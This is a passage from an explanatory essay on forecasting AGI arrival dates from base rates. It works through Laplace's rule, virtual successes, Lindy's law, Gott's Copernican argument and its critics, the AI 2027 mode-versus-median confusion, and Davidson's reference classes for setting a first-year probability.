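The four forecasts for 2036 are almost identical because the chance of arrival in the next ten years depends mainly on the average value of p. The chance of a very long wait depends on how likely p is to be far below its average. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes the overall survival curve as an average of many curves, one for each possible hazard. The high-hazard curves fall early, so the average gets closer and closer to the low-hazard curves. According to Ord, this continues only if hazards arbitrarily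 close to zero are possible. If the forecaster were certain that p was at least 1 in 5,000, for example, the curve would eventually decline at about that rate and would no longer have a heavy tail.

The mean wait is the sum of the survival probabilities, starting with the certainty that AGI hasn't arrived before the first trial. With one virtual success, the sum is

1 + 369/370 + 369/371 + 369/372 + …

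The terms shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit. In general, they shrink roughly like 1/mᵛ after m years, where v is the number of virtual successes, so the sum is finite only if v is above 1. Even when the mean is infinite, the survival curve falls to zero, so the model implies that AGI will eventually arrive, and every quantile is a finite date.

When v, the number of virtual successes, is above 1, the mean wait exists but isn't much use. It equals (vN + n − 1)/(v − 1), where 1/N is the first-trial probability and n is the number of failures. With N = 300 and v = 1.1, the mean is 3,990 years, while the median is only about 350. Capping the wait doesn't help either, because the mean then depends mostly on the cap, and nobody has a good way to choose one. With one virtual success, counting every wait above 10,000 years as 10,000 gives a mean of about 1,230 years, and raising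 the cap to a million gives about 2,900.

### Another scale, another mode

The next year is the most likely period only when the forecaster divides the future into periods of equal length. Here is the same forecast, with one virtual success and a starting chance of 1/300, divided mostly into tenfold ranges.

| Wait from the end of 2026 | Chance of AGI in this range | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
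| Year 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Years 2 to 10 | 2.4% | 0.26% |
| Years 11 to 100 | 19% | 0.21% |
| Years 101 to 1,000 | 52% | 0.057% |
| Years 1,001 to 10,000 | 23% | 0.003% |
| Later | 3.6% | – |

The first row has the highest chance per year, but the range from 101 to 1,000 years has the highest total chance and contains the median.

The exact position of the second peak takes a line of calculus. In continuous time, the chance of no AGI for another t years is B/(B + t), where B is the median wait of 369 years. The density per year is B/(B + t)², which is highest at t = 0. To get the density per unit of log time, multiply by t:

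tB/(B + t)².

This is highest at t = B, the median, and on a log scale the curve is a symmetric bell. With other values of v, the peak on that scale is at a wait of one divided by the current hazard, which generally isn't the median. With half a virtual success, the peak is at about two thirds of the median wait.

If the forecaster takes the logarithm of the time since 1956 instead of the time from now, the peak moves to 2255, which is the median someone would have given in 1956. The median of the current forecast stays at 2395 on all of these scales, because half the probability lies before that year however the forecaster measures time.

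When trials are 1% increases in computing power instead of calendar years, AI is still most likely to arrive on the next trial, but the next year may not be the most likely one. If growth in computing power speeds up, a later year will contain more trials and may therefore be more likely.

### Why the dates recede

Laplace's rule gives a median date for AGI of 2085 as of the end of 2020, and 2097 as of the end of 2026. With one virtual success, each year without AGI moves the median two years later, because the calendar advances by a year and the median remaining wait also grows by a year. With half a virtual success, each year without AGI moves the median about four years later. The most likely year moves by only one, for example from 2027 to 2028.

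A forecaster whose median date moves two years later for every year that passes seems to be avoiding refutation. The shift also seems to break a basic rule of Bayesian reasoning, that people shouldn't expect to change their minds in a known direction. The forecaster with a median of 2395 is almost certain to give a later one next year.

But that rule applies to probabilities, and this forecaster's probabilities satisfy it. At the end of 2026, the forecaster gives AGI a 16.70% chance of arriving by 2100. There is a 1 in 370 chance that AGI arrives within the next year, which would raise that probability to 100%. Otherwise it falls to 16.48%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 16.70%, because the rare large rise offsets the likely small fall. Medians don't have to average out this way, so a forecaster can expect the median to move later without being inconsistent.

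As with the hidden die, failures change the forecaster's estimate but not the difficulty of the task, a point Ord also makes.

It is better to judge forecasters by how much probability they gave to the years that have already passed than by whether their dates recede. Someone who started in 1956 with a chance of 1/300 and one virtual success gave AGI a 19% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, so its absence is not very surprising. Someone who started with Laplace's rule gave it a 98.6% chance, so its absence would be a big surprise to them, even though both medians have receded by the same number of years.

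### When a mode passes for a median

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how easily people confuse the most likely year with the median. In it, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously worked at OpenAI.

The AI 2027 team started with Kokotajlo's median of 2027, but by publication his median had moved to 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and changing it "would be annoying". The other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Eli Lifland, another co-author, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that basically everyone on the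 team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to the modal one.

In January 2026, after the group released a new model, several newspapers reported what they took to be a long delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprinted Guardian article, mentions that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess, then says the authors now expect autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The 2027 figure was a mode, while the newer one came from running the model with median input values.

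The forecasters replied the same month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They called such comparisons "wrong, but tricky", and accepted some of the blame for giving their old medians and new modes little prominence. In the comments, they said they had written to each publication and the only one to answer had denied any error.

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had become later, though Kokotajlo's had moved by only about two and a half years.

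AI 2027 argued for its mode using evidence about how AI was progressing. In a semi-informative prior, the mode follows from the assumption of a constant chance alone, and it can be centuries from the median. A headline that gave 2027 as the median in the running example would be 368 years too early.

### What to report

The group's later practice is a better model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035 of an "automated coder", an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Both figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Stating two dated probabilities and a condition takes little space and, unlike a single year, shows that Halstead gives a 20% chance to a date after January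 2035.

For the running example, a comparable report would be:

- **Condition:** no AGI by the end of 2026, a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year, and one virtual success.
- **Next year's chance:** 0.27%.
- **Probabilities by stated years:** 2.6% by the end of 2036, 6% by 2050 and 17% by 2100.
- **Quantiles:** 10% by 2067, 25% by 2149, 50% by 2395 and 75% by 3133.

A forecast should give the probabilities by stated years first, because the later quantiles depend on a much bolder assumption. The 75% date depends on the chance of AGI in a year of research staying the same for eleven centuries, which few people would defend. Changing the number of virtual successes also moves the distant dates by centuries but hardly affects the figure for 2036. Someone deciding whether to fund a twenty-year project needs to know the chance of AGI within twenty years, which is 5% in this forecast,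 and can ignore the median.

### Does a skewed forecast favour short-term preparation?

Fallenstein and Mennen's argument for short-term strategies, quoted in MIRI's announcement, compares a Pareto distribution with a normal distribution (bell curve) that has the same median. We can test this argument by comparing the chance of the event in the next ten years under several distributions. The first column of figures uses a median wait of 70 years, as in the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, and the second uses 369 years. The normal distributions exclude negative waits, which shifts their medians very slightly.

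| Distribution of the remaining wait | Next ten years, median 70 years | Next ten years, median 369 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half a virtual success | 16% | 3.8% |
| One virtual success | 12.5% | 2.6% |
| Known constant chance | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Uniform, ending at twice the median | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Log-normal, standard deviation of 1 in natural-log units | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| Normal, standard deviation half the median | 2.1% | 0.3% |
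| Normal, standard deviation a third of the median | 0.4% | 0.04% |

Fallenstein and Mennen are right by a wide margin when the comparison is with a normal distribution. With a median of 70 years, the forecast with one virtual success makes AI about six times as likely to arrive in the next ten years as the wider normal distribution does, and over thirty times as likely as the narrower one does.

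Most of the extra probability in the next ten years comes from having the peak at the start rather than from skewness. The log-normal distribution is strongly skewed and has a heavy tail, yet it gives the next ten years little more probability than the wider bell curve when the median is 70 years, and much less when it is 369. A known constant chance also puts the peak at the start, and with a 70-year median, switching from that to one virtual success raises the ten-year probability only from 9.4% to 12.5%. The case for short-term preparation therefore rests largely on the constant-chance assumption, which also makes the next year the most likely one.

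The comparison also assumes that the forecaster is sure of the median and unsure of the distribution's shape. That may suit someone who has taken a median from a survey. But in Davidson's method, the forecaster chooses a first-trial probability and the median follows from it. If the forecaster starts with a known yearly chance of 1 in 370 and then adds uncertainty, the median moves from 256 years to 369, but the chance for the next ten years barely changes, from 2.7% to 2.6%, so the forecaster has no new reason to prepare for the short term.

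Long-term work can still be worthwhile when early arrival is more likely. Suppose a project needs thirty years to pay off and is useless if the event comes sooner. With a median of 70 years, it has an 89% chance of finishing in time under the wider normal distribution and a 70% chance with one virtual success. Switching from the first forecast to the second cuts the project's expected value by about a fifth, and makes preparation that helps only if the event comes within ten years six times as valuable. How to divide a budget between them still depends on what each costs and how much good it would do if it came in time.

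Fallenstein and Mennen's choice of shape is easier to defend for their own target, the point when people have a clear idea of how much work remains. Before then, almost by definition, people have little evidence about whether that point is close. For AGI itself, a forecaster who can judge how far current systems are from it has a reason to move the peak.

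## Forecasting from age alone: Lindy's law and Gott's argument

A forecaster who knows only how long something has lasted can still estimate how much longer it will last. One basis is Lindy's law, which holds that things that have lasted a long time tend to keep lasting. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) reaches a similar forecast by assuming that we are not observing at a special moment. Both can give a median of 70 more years for the wait for AGI, almost the same as Laplace's rule. But the same reasoning applied to the recent run of fast progress in AI gives a median of only 7 to 14 more years for that run, and age alone doesn't settle which duration a forecaster should use.

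### Three versions of Lindy's law

The name comes from an anecdote about Lindy's, a New York delicatessen whose regulars predicted the length of comedians' careers. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot turned it into a statistical claim in 1982, and the writer Nassim Taleb developed it thirty years later in *Antifragile*. Ord finds that people use the name for three different claims:

- Expected remaining life grows with age.
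- Mean remaining life equals age.
- Median remaining life equals age.

The first claim is true of any lifetime whose hazard keeps falling. The other two are much more exact, and each holds only for a particular survival curve.

Call the survival curve S(t). The mean remaining life at age t is the area under the curve beyond t, divided by S(t). If that always equals t, then

∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du = t·S(t).

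Differentiating both sides gives −S(t) = S(t) + t·S′(t), so S′(t)/S(t) = −2/t. The only curves that satisfy this are proportional to 1/t², a power law with exponent 2. (*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, a 2024 paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, uses the same derivation but gives the exponent of the density, which is one higher.)

If the median remaining life always equals the age, the chance S(t) of surviving to age t must halve whenever t doubles, so S(2t) = S(t)/2. A power law 1/tᵅ does this only when α = 1. The other claim requires α = 2, so the two can't both hold. Ord credits both results to a 2017 paper by Iddo Eliazar.

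These exponents equal the number of virtual successes in the continuous-time formula when no virtual years are added. Ord also describes a model of Taleb's in which a thing's health drifts up and down at random and its life ends when its health falls to a minimum level. This model gives an exponent of one half and a median remaining life of three times the age, much like the Jeffreys prior. After 70 years without AGI, the three exponents give very different forecasts.

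| Assumption | Exponent | Median wait | Mean wait | AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean remaining wait equals age | 2 | 29 years | 70 years | 23% |
| Median remaining wait equals age | 1 | 70 years | infinite | 12.5% |
| Taleb's random drift | 0.5 | 210 years | infinite | 6.5% |

So "it will probably last as long again" is an incomplete forecast. The chance of AGI by 2036 is nearly twice as high if "as long again" refers to the mean rather than the median.

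### Why things that never get sturdier can follow the law

Taleb explains the effect by saying that some things gain strength from the shocks they survive. But the hidden die produced it without any such gain, and Ord derives a power law from the same kind of uncertainty. If the hazard is a constant k, equally likely to take any value from zero to K, the averaged survival curve is

(1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

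When Kt is large, this is close to 1/(Kt), the power law with exponent 1. Radioactive isotopes are a physical example. Within one isotope, an atom's chance of decaying in the next year doesn't depend on its age, but an atom of an unidentified isotope that has gone a long time without decaying probably has a long half-life. The Lindy effect therefore appears across a mix of isotopes but not within any single one.

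One objection in the LessWrong discussion *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* is that technology improves, so AGI should become more likely each year. Ord's calculation covers some cases of this kind. If the hazard grows as k·tᵝ and k is again unknown, the survival curve still ends up as a power law, with exponent β + 1. If the hazard grows in proportion to elapsed time, the exponent is 2. The median wait after 70 years is then 29 years instead of 70, and it still grows by about five months with each further year of failure.

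If the hazard rate can't fall below some positive minimum, the distribution of waiting times has no heavy tail and the Lindy effect fades. For example, someone certain that AGI has at least a 1% chance of arriving each year can never have a median remaining wait above 69 years, however long the search goes on.

Lindy's law no longer holds if the hazard grows exponentially. Suppose the annual chance of AGI grows by 5% a year from an unknown starting level. The forecaster's estimate of the current hazard is then about 5% a year and the median wait about 14 years, whether the field is 70 years old or 700. Ord suggests that this may be why human lifespans don't follow Lindy's law, since the risk of death rises exponentially in later life. The same reasoning could apply to AI, because computing power has grown roughly exponentially. Anyone who thinks the chance of success grows in proportion to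 computing power has no reason to expect the remaining wait to match the elapsed one.

### Gott's argument

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that the timing of his visit wasn't special, so the visit was equally likely to come at any point in the Wall's lifetime. There was then a 50% chance that between a quarter and three quarters of that lifetime had passed, in which case the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit.

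In general, let T be the age and t the remaining time. The fraction of the total already past is T/(T + t), and Gott treats every value between zero and one as equally likely. The chance of lasting at least t more is therefore

T/(T + t).

For a 95% range, Gott takes the fraction already past to be between 1/40 and 39/40, which puts the remaining time between T/39 and 39T. In his best-known application, he used the human species' age of 200,000 years to conclude with 95% confidence that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. For the 70-year wait for AGI, the range is 1.8 to 2,730 more years, which puts its arrival between late 2028 and the year 4756.

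Gott's formula is the same as the time-invariant rule. Laplace's rule with yearly trials differs only by one extra year, giving 71/(71 + t) instead of 70/(70 + t).

The forecasts match because Gott's random moment has the same effect as the one virtual success that Sevilla and Erdil had to add to get a usable forecast. If things of some kind end at a constant rate λ, and an observer finds one in progress at a random moment, its age T has density λe^(−λT). Multiplying this by the scale-free prior 1/λ cancels the λ and leaves e^(−λT). One virtual success and T years without the event give the same weight to each value of λ.

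### Does knowing the age spoil the argument?

The physicist Carlton Caves made the most detailed objection to Gott's rule. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) describes a prisoner who knows that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts, and who wakes to find that the timer has run for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives a two-thirds chance that the gas is at least ten minutes away, but the prisoner already knows that it will arrive in exactly ten minutes.

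If the dial were hidden, Gott's assumption that the present is a random moment would be reasonable, because the prisoner could have woken at any point in the 30 minutes. Reading the dial removes that uncertainty. Caves argues that the forecast then depends only on the prisoner's prior beliefs about the total duration, after ruling out durations shorter than the time already elapsed. Gott knew the Wall's age, so on this view his forecast needed a prior for how long such walls last.

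Caves found that Gott's rule is justified only if the prior density for the total duration T is proportional to 1/T², which means the forecaster can't identify any typical time scale. In that case, Caves accepts the rule as the best available. But he thinks most of Gott's examples do have time scales. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so Gott's rule gave it an even chance of lasting at least another 123 years. If an established journal instead faces a constant risk of closing, with an average remaining life of 60 years, its chance of surviving that long is 13%.

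A first-trial probability for AGI is this sort of time scale. With one virtual success, a forecaster who starts at 1 in 300 per year gets a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 12.5% from Gott's rule. Caves's objection therefore applies to the forecast unless the forecaster has no idea how long ambitious research projects take.

Gott had already accepted part of this criticism. In a 1994 exchange in *Nature*, P. Buch objected that Gott's rule needs a prior whose total is infinite and that it fails for radioactive decay. Gott replied that the total becomes finite once the forecaster accounts for the age, and that his rule doesn't apply when the decay rate is known. He endorsed a Bayesian version with a prior of 1/T, where T is the total lifetime, and argued that this prior is the right one for an observer with no information. Observing the age multiplies the prior by another 1/T, because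 the present is assumed equally likely to be any moment in the lifetime, and this gives the 1/T² he needed.

Caves thinks this version is wrong because it ignores that long-lasting things are more likely to be in progress when someone looks. Correcting for this multiplies the density by T, which cancels one of the two factors of 1/T. The remaining 1/T has an infinite integral, so it gives no forecast.

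Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, reply that a forecaster can apply the 1/T prior directly to things now in progress, which already allows for the correction. They concede that rationality doesn't require either choice. They also think Caves attacks a universal rule that Gott didn't intend, since Gott says that data on lifetimes should come first. But they note that Gott doesn't always follow this advice, as when he invited readers to forecast how long their romantic relationships would last.

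### Ignorance and equal chances

Other critics doubt that ignorance can justify any numbers. Goodman (1994) raised this objection in *Future prospects discussed*, a letter to *Nature*, and readers raised it again in the comments on *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber. They argued that someone who knows nothing about an event isn't entitled to call it as likely as not, and one of them wrote that "even-handedness for its own sake cannot solve the problem of ignorance."

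Gott defended his prior by saying that any intelligent observer could agree on it, and that its results match the Copernican principle, the assumption that we do not occupy a special position. Monton and Kierland find this circular, since the prior was supposed to support the Copernican principle. They prefer an argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that a forecaster with no relevant knowledge should make numerically the same predictions whether the clock reads ten minutes or ten years. This is a good argument for the 1/T prior, but it works only for someone with no view about whether minutes or years are more plausible, and few people are in that position about AGI.

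The philosopher Elliott Sober takes a harder line in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument* (2003). He treats the random-moment assumption as an empirical claim with testable consequences, and advises anyone without data to collect some. Monton and Kierland answer with the example of a visitor to a geyser park who knows nothing about geysers and sees one that has run for ten minutes and another that has run for years. The visitor would be astonished if the older one stopped just then, and they think that reaction is reasonable even before anyone collects data. The example makes a decent case for the first version of Lindy's law, but it doesn't support a particular formula.

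*Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001) raises four objections: that Gott's predictions are weaker than they seem, that he wrongly assumes humanity will not last forever, that some versions of his argument conflict with Bayesian updating, and that the argument refutes itself. The first two also apply to AGI forecasts. A 95% range from 2028 to 4756 rules out very little, and the formula assigns zero probability to AGI never arriving.

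Monton and Kierland convincingly answer the complaint about updating. They show that a forecaster who applies the rule at ten minutes, and then learns that the geyser is still running at twenty, gets the same forecast as someone who first applies it at twenty. In a note added in 2005, Monton wrote that he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right" when there is no other information.

### Who asks when AGI will arrive

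Gott warned against using the rule at a friend's wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. He also excluded the age of the universe, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang. In both cases, observers are not spread evenly over the lifetime of what they observe.

People who ask when AGI will arrive aren't spread evenly over the wait for it either. Far more people ask now than in 1970, and if interest keeps growing until AGI arrives, most of those who ever ask will do so near the end. A typical person asking should then expect to wait less than 70 more years.

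Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, made a similar correction to Gott's forecast for humanity. He measured time by the number of people born instead of by years, because most of the humans who have lived so far were born late in our history. A forecast of AGI can likewise count the people who have taken an interest in AI timing. Gott's argument then gives a one-half chance that their total will at least double before AGI arrives, so the forecast depends on how fast the total grows and not on the 70 years since 1956. If the total doubles every five years, the median wait is five years and the chance of AGI within ten years is 75%. If it doubles every ten years, the median wait is ten years and the chance of AGI within ten years is 50%.

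Neither set of figures makes a good forecast, because both depend on how many people will later become interested in the subject. If the number of newcomers stayed at today's level instead of growing, the median in the first example would rise from five years to seven. Interest also rises and falls, and the same calculation during the AI boom of the early 1980s would have put AGI only a few years away. People are also interested largely because AI systems have improved, so counting them uses evidence about progress that Davidson's isolated forecaster must ignore. The objection still seriously weakens Gott's rule, because someone who reads about AI timing after an impressive new model comes out is a lot like the wedding guest.

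Bostrom also objects that Gott's argument works only if the observer couldn't have looked before the thing began or after it ended. That is rarely true of walls or plays, but the objection matters less for AGI, because nobody will ask when it will first arrive once it has.

### What the tests can show

Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. According to Ord, 42 had closed by 2016, all within their 95% ranges. Gott also tested it on the 313 world leaders in power that day. In a later paper on human spaceflight, he reported a 94.55% success rate for the leaders. One case was still undecided, and the figure assumes that nobody stays in office past the age of 100.

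Caves was unimpressed by the predictions for the plays because the ranges were so wide. *Cats* had run for 3,885 days, so its predicted range was another 100 days to 415 years. It was still running when he checked again at the end of November 1999, and it closed in September 2000. At the time of that check, the rule gave it a one in five chance of lasting at least another 68.6 years.

A more basic problem is that Gott's ranges can have the right success rate overall and still be unreliable for things of a particular age. Anything has between 1/40 and 39/40 of its life behind it for 95% of that life. If Gott picks things without regard to age, about 95% of his ranges will therefore be right, whatever the distribution of lifetimes. Ord makes this point for the median and notes that when Gott tested his ranges on human lifespans using actuarial tables, 96% were right. But a 60-year-old does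 not have an even chance of reaching 120. The rule overestimates the remaining years of the old and underestimates those of the young, and these errors balance in a sample of mixed ages.

Caves tried to test Gott's rule by betting on dogs of known age. In December 1999, he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its current age. By Gott's rule, the six bets together were worth an expected $3,000 to Gott.

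Gott declined the bet. He told Physics World, in *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), that it was biased and that his 95% ranges would hold for about 95% of all 24 dogs. In a follow-up also called *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) reported that all six dogs had died, so he would have won every bet. Gott was probably right about the 24 dogs, but forecasting AGI is like betting on one dog whose age everyone knows.

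Caves also discusses two baseball teams, which are closer to the AGI case because their fans were waiting for a success. In 1996, the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott gave a 95% range of 1999 to 5077 for their next title. They won in 2005. Caves calculates that they had a 10% chance of winning by then under Gott's rule, compared with 26% if every club had an equal chance each year. The Chicago Cubs had not won since 1908, and in 2008 the rule gave them an even chance of waiting at least another 99 years. They won in 2016. These cases show how much a single fact about comparable cases, here the number of clubs, can change the forecast, although two famous droughts are not a fair sample.

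Studies of whole sets of lifetimes give mixed results. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) examines extinctions among even-toed ungulates, the group that includes deer and cattle. It plots the number of species that survive to each age on several scales to find which gives the straightest line. A straight line means a constant hazard if only the vertical scale is logarithmic, and a power law if both scales are. The constant hazard fits, so an old species in this group is as likely to die out as a young one.

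*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measures how long facts last in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between people, places or things. Over most of the observed range, older facts are less likely to be superseded, which supports the first version of Lindy's law. But a log-normal curve fits the lifetimes better than the alternative the study tried. The hazard of a log-normal curve rises before it falls, and the curve isn't a power law, so neither of the two exact versions would hold.

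*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests Lindy's law on a single technology, the wheeled changing huts that swimmers used from about 1735 to the early 1920s. The results follow from arithmetic alone, so we can't learn anything from them about bathing machines or technology. For each year, the post predicts a total lifetime of twice the current age and counts the prediction as correct if it is within 25% of the truth. The prediction meets that standard whenever between 37.5% and 62.5% of the lifetime has passed, so it is correct for about a quarter of the huts' history, and would be for anything with a finite lifetime. The post's best multiplier, 1.25 times the current age, is right 40% of the time for a similar reason.

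### Seventy years of waiting, fourteen years of growth

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander applies Lindy's law to the growth of AI capabilities rather than to the wait for AGI. He agrees with people who say that every exponential trend eventually flattens, but argues that this doesn't show when it will happen. He would rather use a model of what drives the trend, such as the growth of data centres, but proposes Lindy's law as the default for those who treat AI as a black box. Dating the trend from 2019, as he says most people "sort of arbitrarily" do, he expects it to last about seven more years and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two.

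The 22% comes from the median version of the law, which gives 2/(7 + 2). But Alexander states the law in terms of how long things last "on average". If the mean remaining life is seven years, the exponent is 2 and the chance of ending within two years rises to 40%.

The choice of start date matters even more. Someone could equally date the trend from 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the deep-learning boom. Here is the median version applied to both dates and to the wait for AGI.

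| What has lasted | Counted from | Age at end of 2026 | Median end | Chance of ending by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for AGI | 1956 | 70 years | 2096 | 12.5% |
| Growth since deep learning took off | 2012 | 14 years | 2040 | 42% |
| Growth since large-scale training began | 2019 | 7 years | 2033 | 59% |

The first row forecasts when AGI will arrive and the other two forecast when growth will slow, so all three could be right. For example, growth might slow in the 2030s and AGI might not arrive until the end of the century. But someone who expects growth to continue until AGI arrives and then end can't accept both of the first two rows, because they would give the same event a 12.5% and a 42% chance of happening by 2036.

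Even without that expectation, the two ages are hard to combine. Counting from 2012, the trend has a 58% chance of lasting through 2036. If ten more years of growth were certain to produce AGI, the chance of AGI by then would be at least 58%, more than four times the 12.5% implied by the age of the field. To keep the 12.5% figure, a forecaster would have to put the chance that ten more years of growth are enough at no more than about 21%, assuming this chance doesn't depend on whether the trend lasts. It does depend on how far current systems are from AGI and how fast they are closing the gap, and a forecaster can't work out either from the age of the field or the trend.

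## Setting the chance of early success from comparable cases

The main criticism of Laplace's rule is that it starts with far too high a probability of AGI, 50% in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. Later failures reduce the error but don't remove it, because under the rule they are the only reason to doubt success next year.

The error is easier to see in an example outside AI. One of Davidson's examples is the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003. Laplace's rule would have given it a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. After 23 years, the rule still gives it a 4% chance of collapsing in 2027 and a 29% chance of collapsing within ten years. These estimates are far too high, because modern office towers hardly ever collapse.

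His other example is nuclear war, counting from 1950, the first full year in which two countries had nuclear weapons. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950 and, after 77 years without one, a 1 in 79 chance in 2027. Davidson would instead set the starting chance from how often all-out wars have broken out between the two most powerful countries. If that starting chance were 1 in 50 a year, the chance for 2027 would be 1 in 127.

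How long the error lasts depends on how low the starting chance should have been. Suppose the right first-trial probability is 1/N, with one virtual success. After n failures, Laplace's rule overstates next year's chance by a factor of

(N + n)/(2 + n).

For N = 300, the factor is 150 at first, about 5 after 70 failures and 1.3 after 1,000. Laplace's rule is therefore good enough only when the record is much longer than N. Davidson thinks this may be true of questions such as how long Christianity will last, where the main evidence is its long history.

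Davidson fixes this by choosing the first-trial probability from reference classes, which are sets of comparable past cases. The forecaster lists several classes that the project belongs to, estimates a first-trial probability from each, and gives more weight to the more relevant classes. Davidson sets these weights by judgement, without a formula.

### From a track record to a first-trial probability

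Few people have a view about the chance of AGI in one particular year of research. They are more likely to have one about how often a serious scientific field reaches its goal within a century, and with one virtual success the conversion is short. Let f be the number of virtual failures. At the outset, the chance of m failures in a row is f/(f + m), so

chance of success within m years = m/(f + m),

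first-trial probability = 1/(f + 1).

If the forecaster wants a chance c of success within m years, the number of virtual failures has to be

f = m(1 − c)/c.

For a 25% chance within 100 years, f is 100 × 0.75/0.25 = 300, and the first-trial probability is 1/301, or about 1/300. For a 50% chance within 50 years, f is 50 and the first-trial probability is about 1/50.

A 25% chance of success within 100 years implies a first-year chance of about 1/300. Dividing 25% by 100 gives 1/400, which is too low because later years count only if the earlier ones fail. Correcting for that gives 1/348, and the figure rises to about 1/300 because each failure also lowers the forecaster's estimate for the years that follow.

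### Davidson's four reference classes

Davidson chose four classes because he could get a number from each, and he doesn't claim they are the most relevant to AGI. He calls all the arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of serious scientific fields | Above 1/3000; 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most informative |
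| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields are now trying to build | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The top row covers technologies that many experts think feasible and that a serious field is explicitly trying to build. Davidson's supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists major advances and how long they took. Physicists went from not knowing about electrons in 1895 to a finished standard model of particle physics by 1970. Biologists hadn't identified the components of DNA in 1927, and by 1957 they understood how it relates to RNA and proteins. Steam engines went on sale in 1712 and generated 80% of total power in the United States by 1860. Across the full list, the average time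 was 78 years and the median was 75. At face value, this suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50.

But the list includes only successes, so it shows how long successful projects took but not how many projects failed. Davidson allows for this by dividing his estimate by a guessed factor of three, which lowers it from 1/100 to his cautious figure of 1/300. He has other reasons for caution too: AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list, it may require thousands of specialised programs, and open-ended exploration may succeed more often than the pursuit of a goal set in advance.

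He counters that researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so decades of sustained effort suggest promise. This is only weak evidence that 1/300 may be too low, since alchemists tried to make gold for centuries. A better reason is that several items on the list measure how long a technology took to spread, while a forecast of AGI is about the first system that qualifies. Solar panels, for example, first appeared in 1881 and supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity by 2017.

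The lower bound of 1/3000 corresponds to about a 3% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, or 1% within 30. Davidson thinks a lower value would be overconfident, given what other fields have achieved in a century and that the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible. In *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he acknowledges that this is an appeal to intuition.

A common objection is that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. Treating AGI as a transformative technology allows this objection to be quantified, because the chance of AGI in a given year can't be higher than the chance of any development on that scale. Davidson assumes that two have happened so far (farming and industrialisation are the usual candidates) and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives an upper bound of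 1 in 130 a year. Without the weighting by progress, two events in the roughly 10,000 years since farming began would suggest a much lower figure of 1 in 5,000 a year. Davidson also notes that there are very few cases and that perhaps none of them compares with AGI.

Mathematical conjectures have the best data. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal recorded when the conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014 were proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. Some were still open, and leaving them out would have made conjectures look easier to resolve than they are. Bergal therefore used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard way to estimate a survival curve when some cases are unfinished. For each age at which a conjecture was resolved, the method takes the conjectures known to be open just before that age and calculates the share that stayed open afterwards.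 Multiplying the shares up to a given age gives the survival curve's value there, which is the estimated fraction of conjectures still open at that age.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely, which implies a rate of ln(2)/117 = 0.0059, or about 1/170 a year. Bergal warns that the sample contains only conjectures that people remember. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the estimated rate too high, and may pay most attention to unusually hard ones, which would make it too low. Davidson himself objects that proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI.

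Davidson has the best data for the class he trusts least. For the most relevant class, he has a list of successes and a guess about failures. The optimistic estimate of 1/50 from scientific fields also exceeds the upper bounds from two of the other classes. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 or perhaps a little more as his best estimate. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

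### What the choice does to the forecast for 2036

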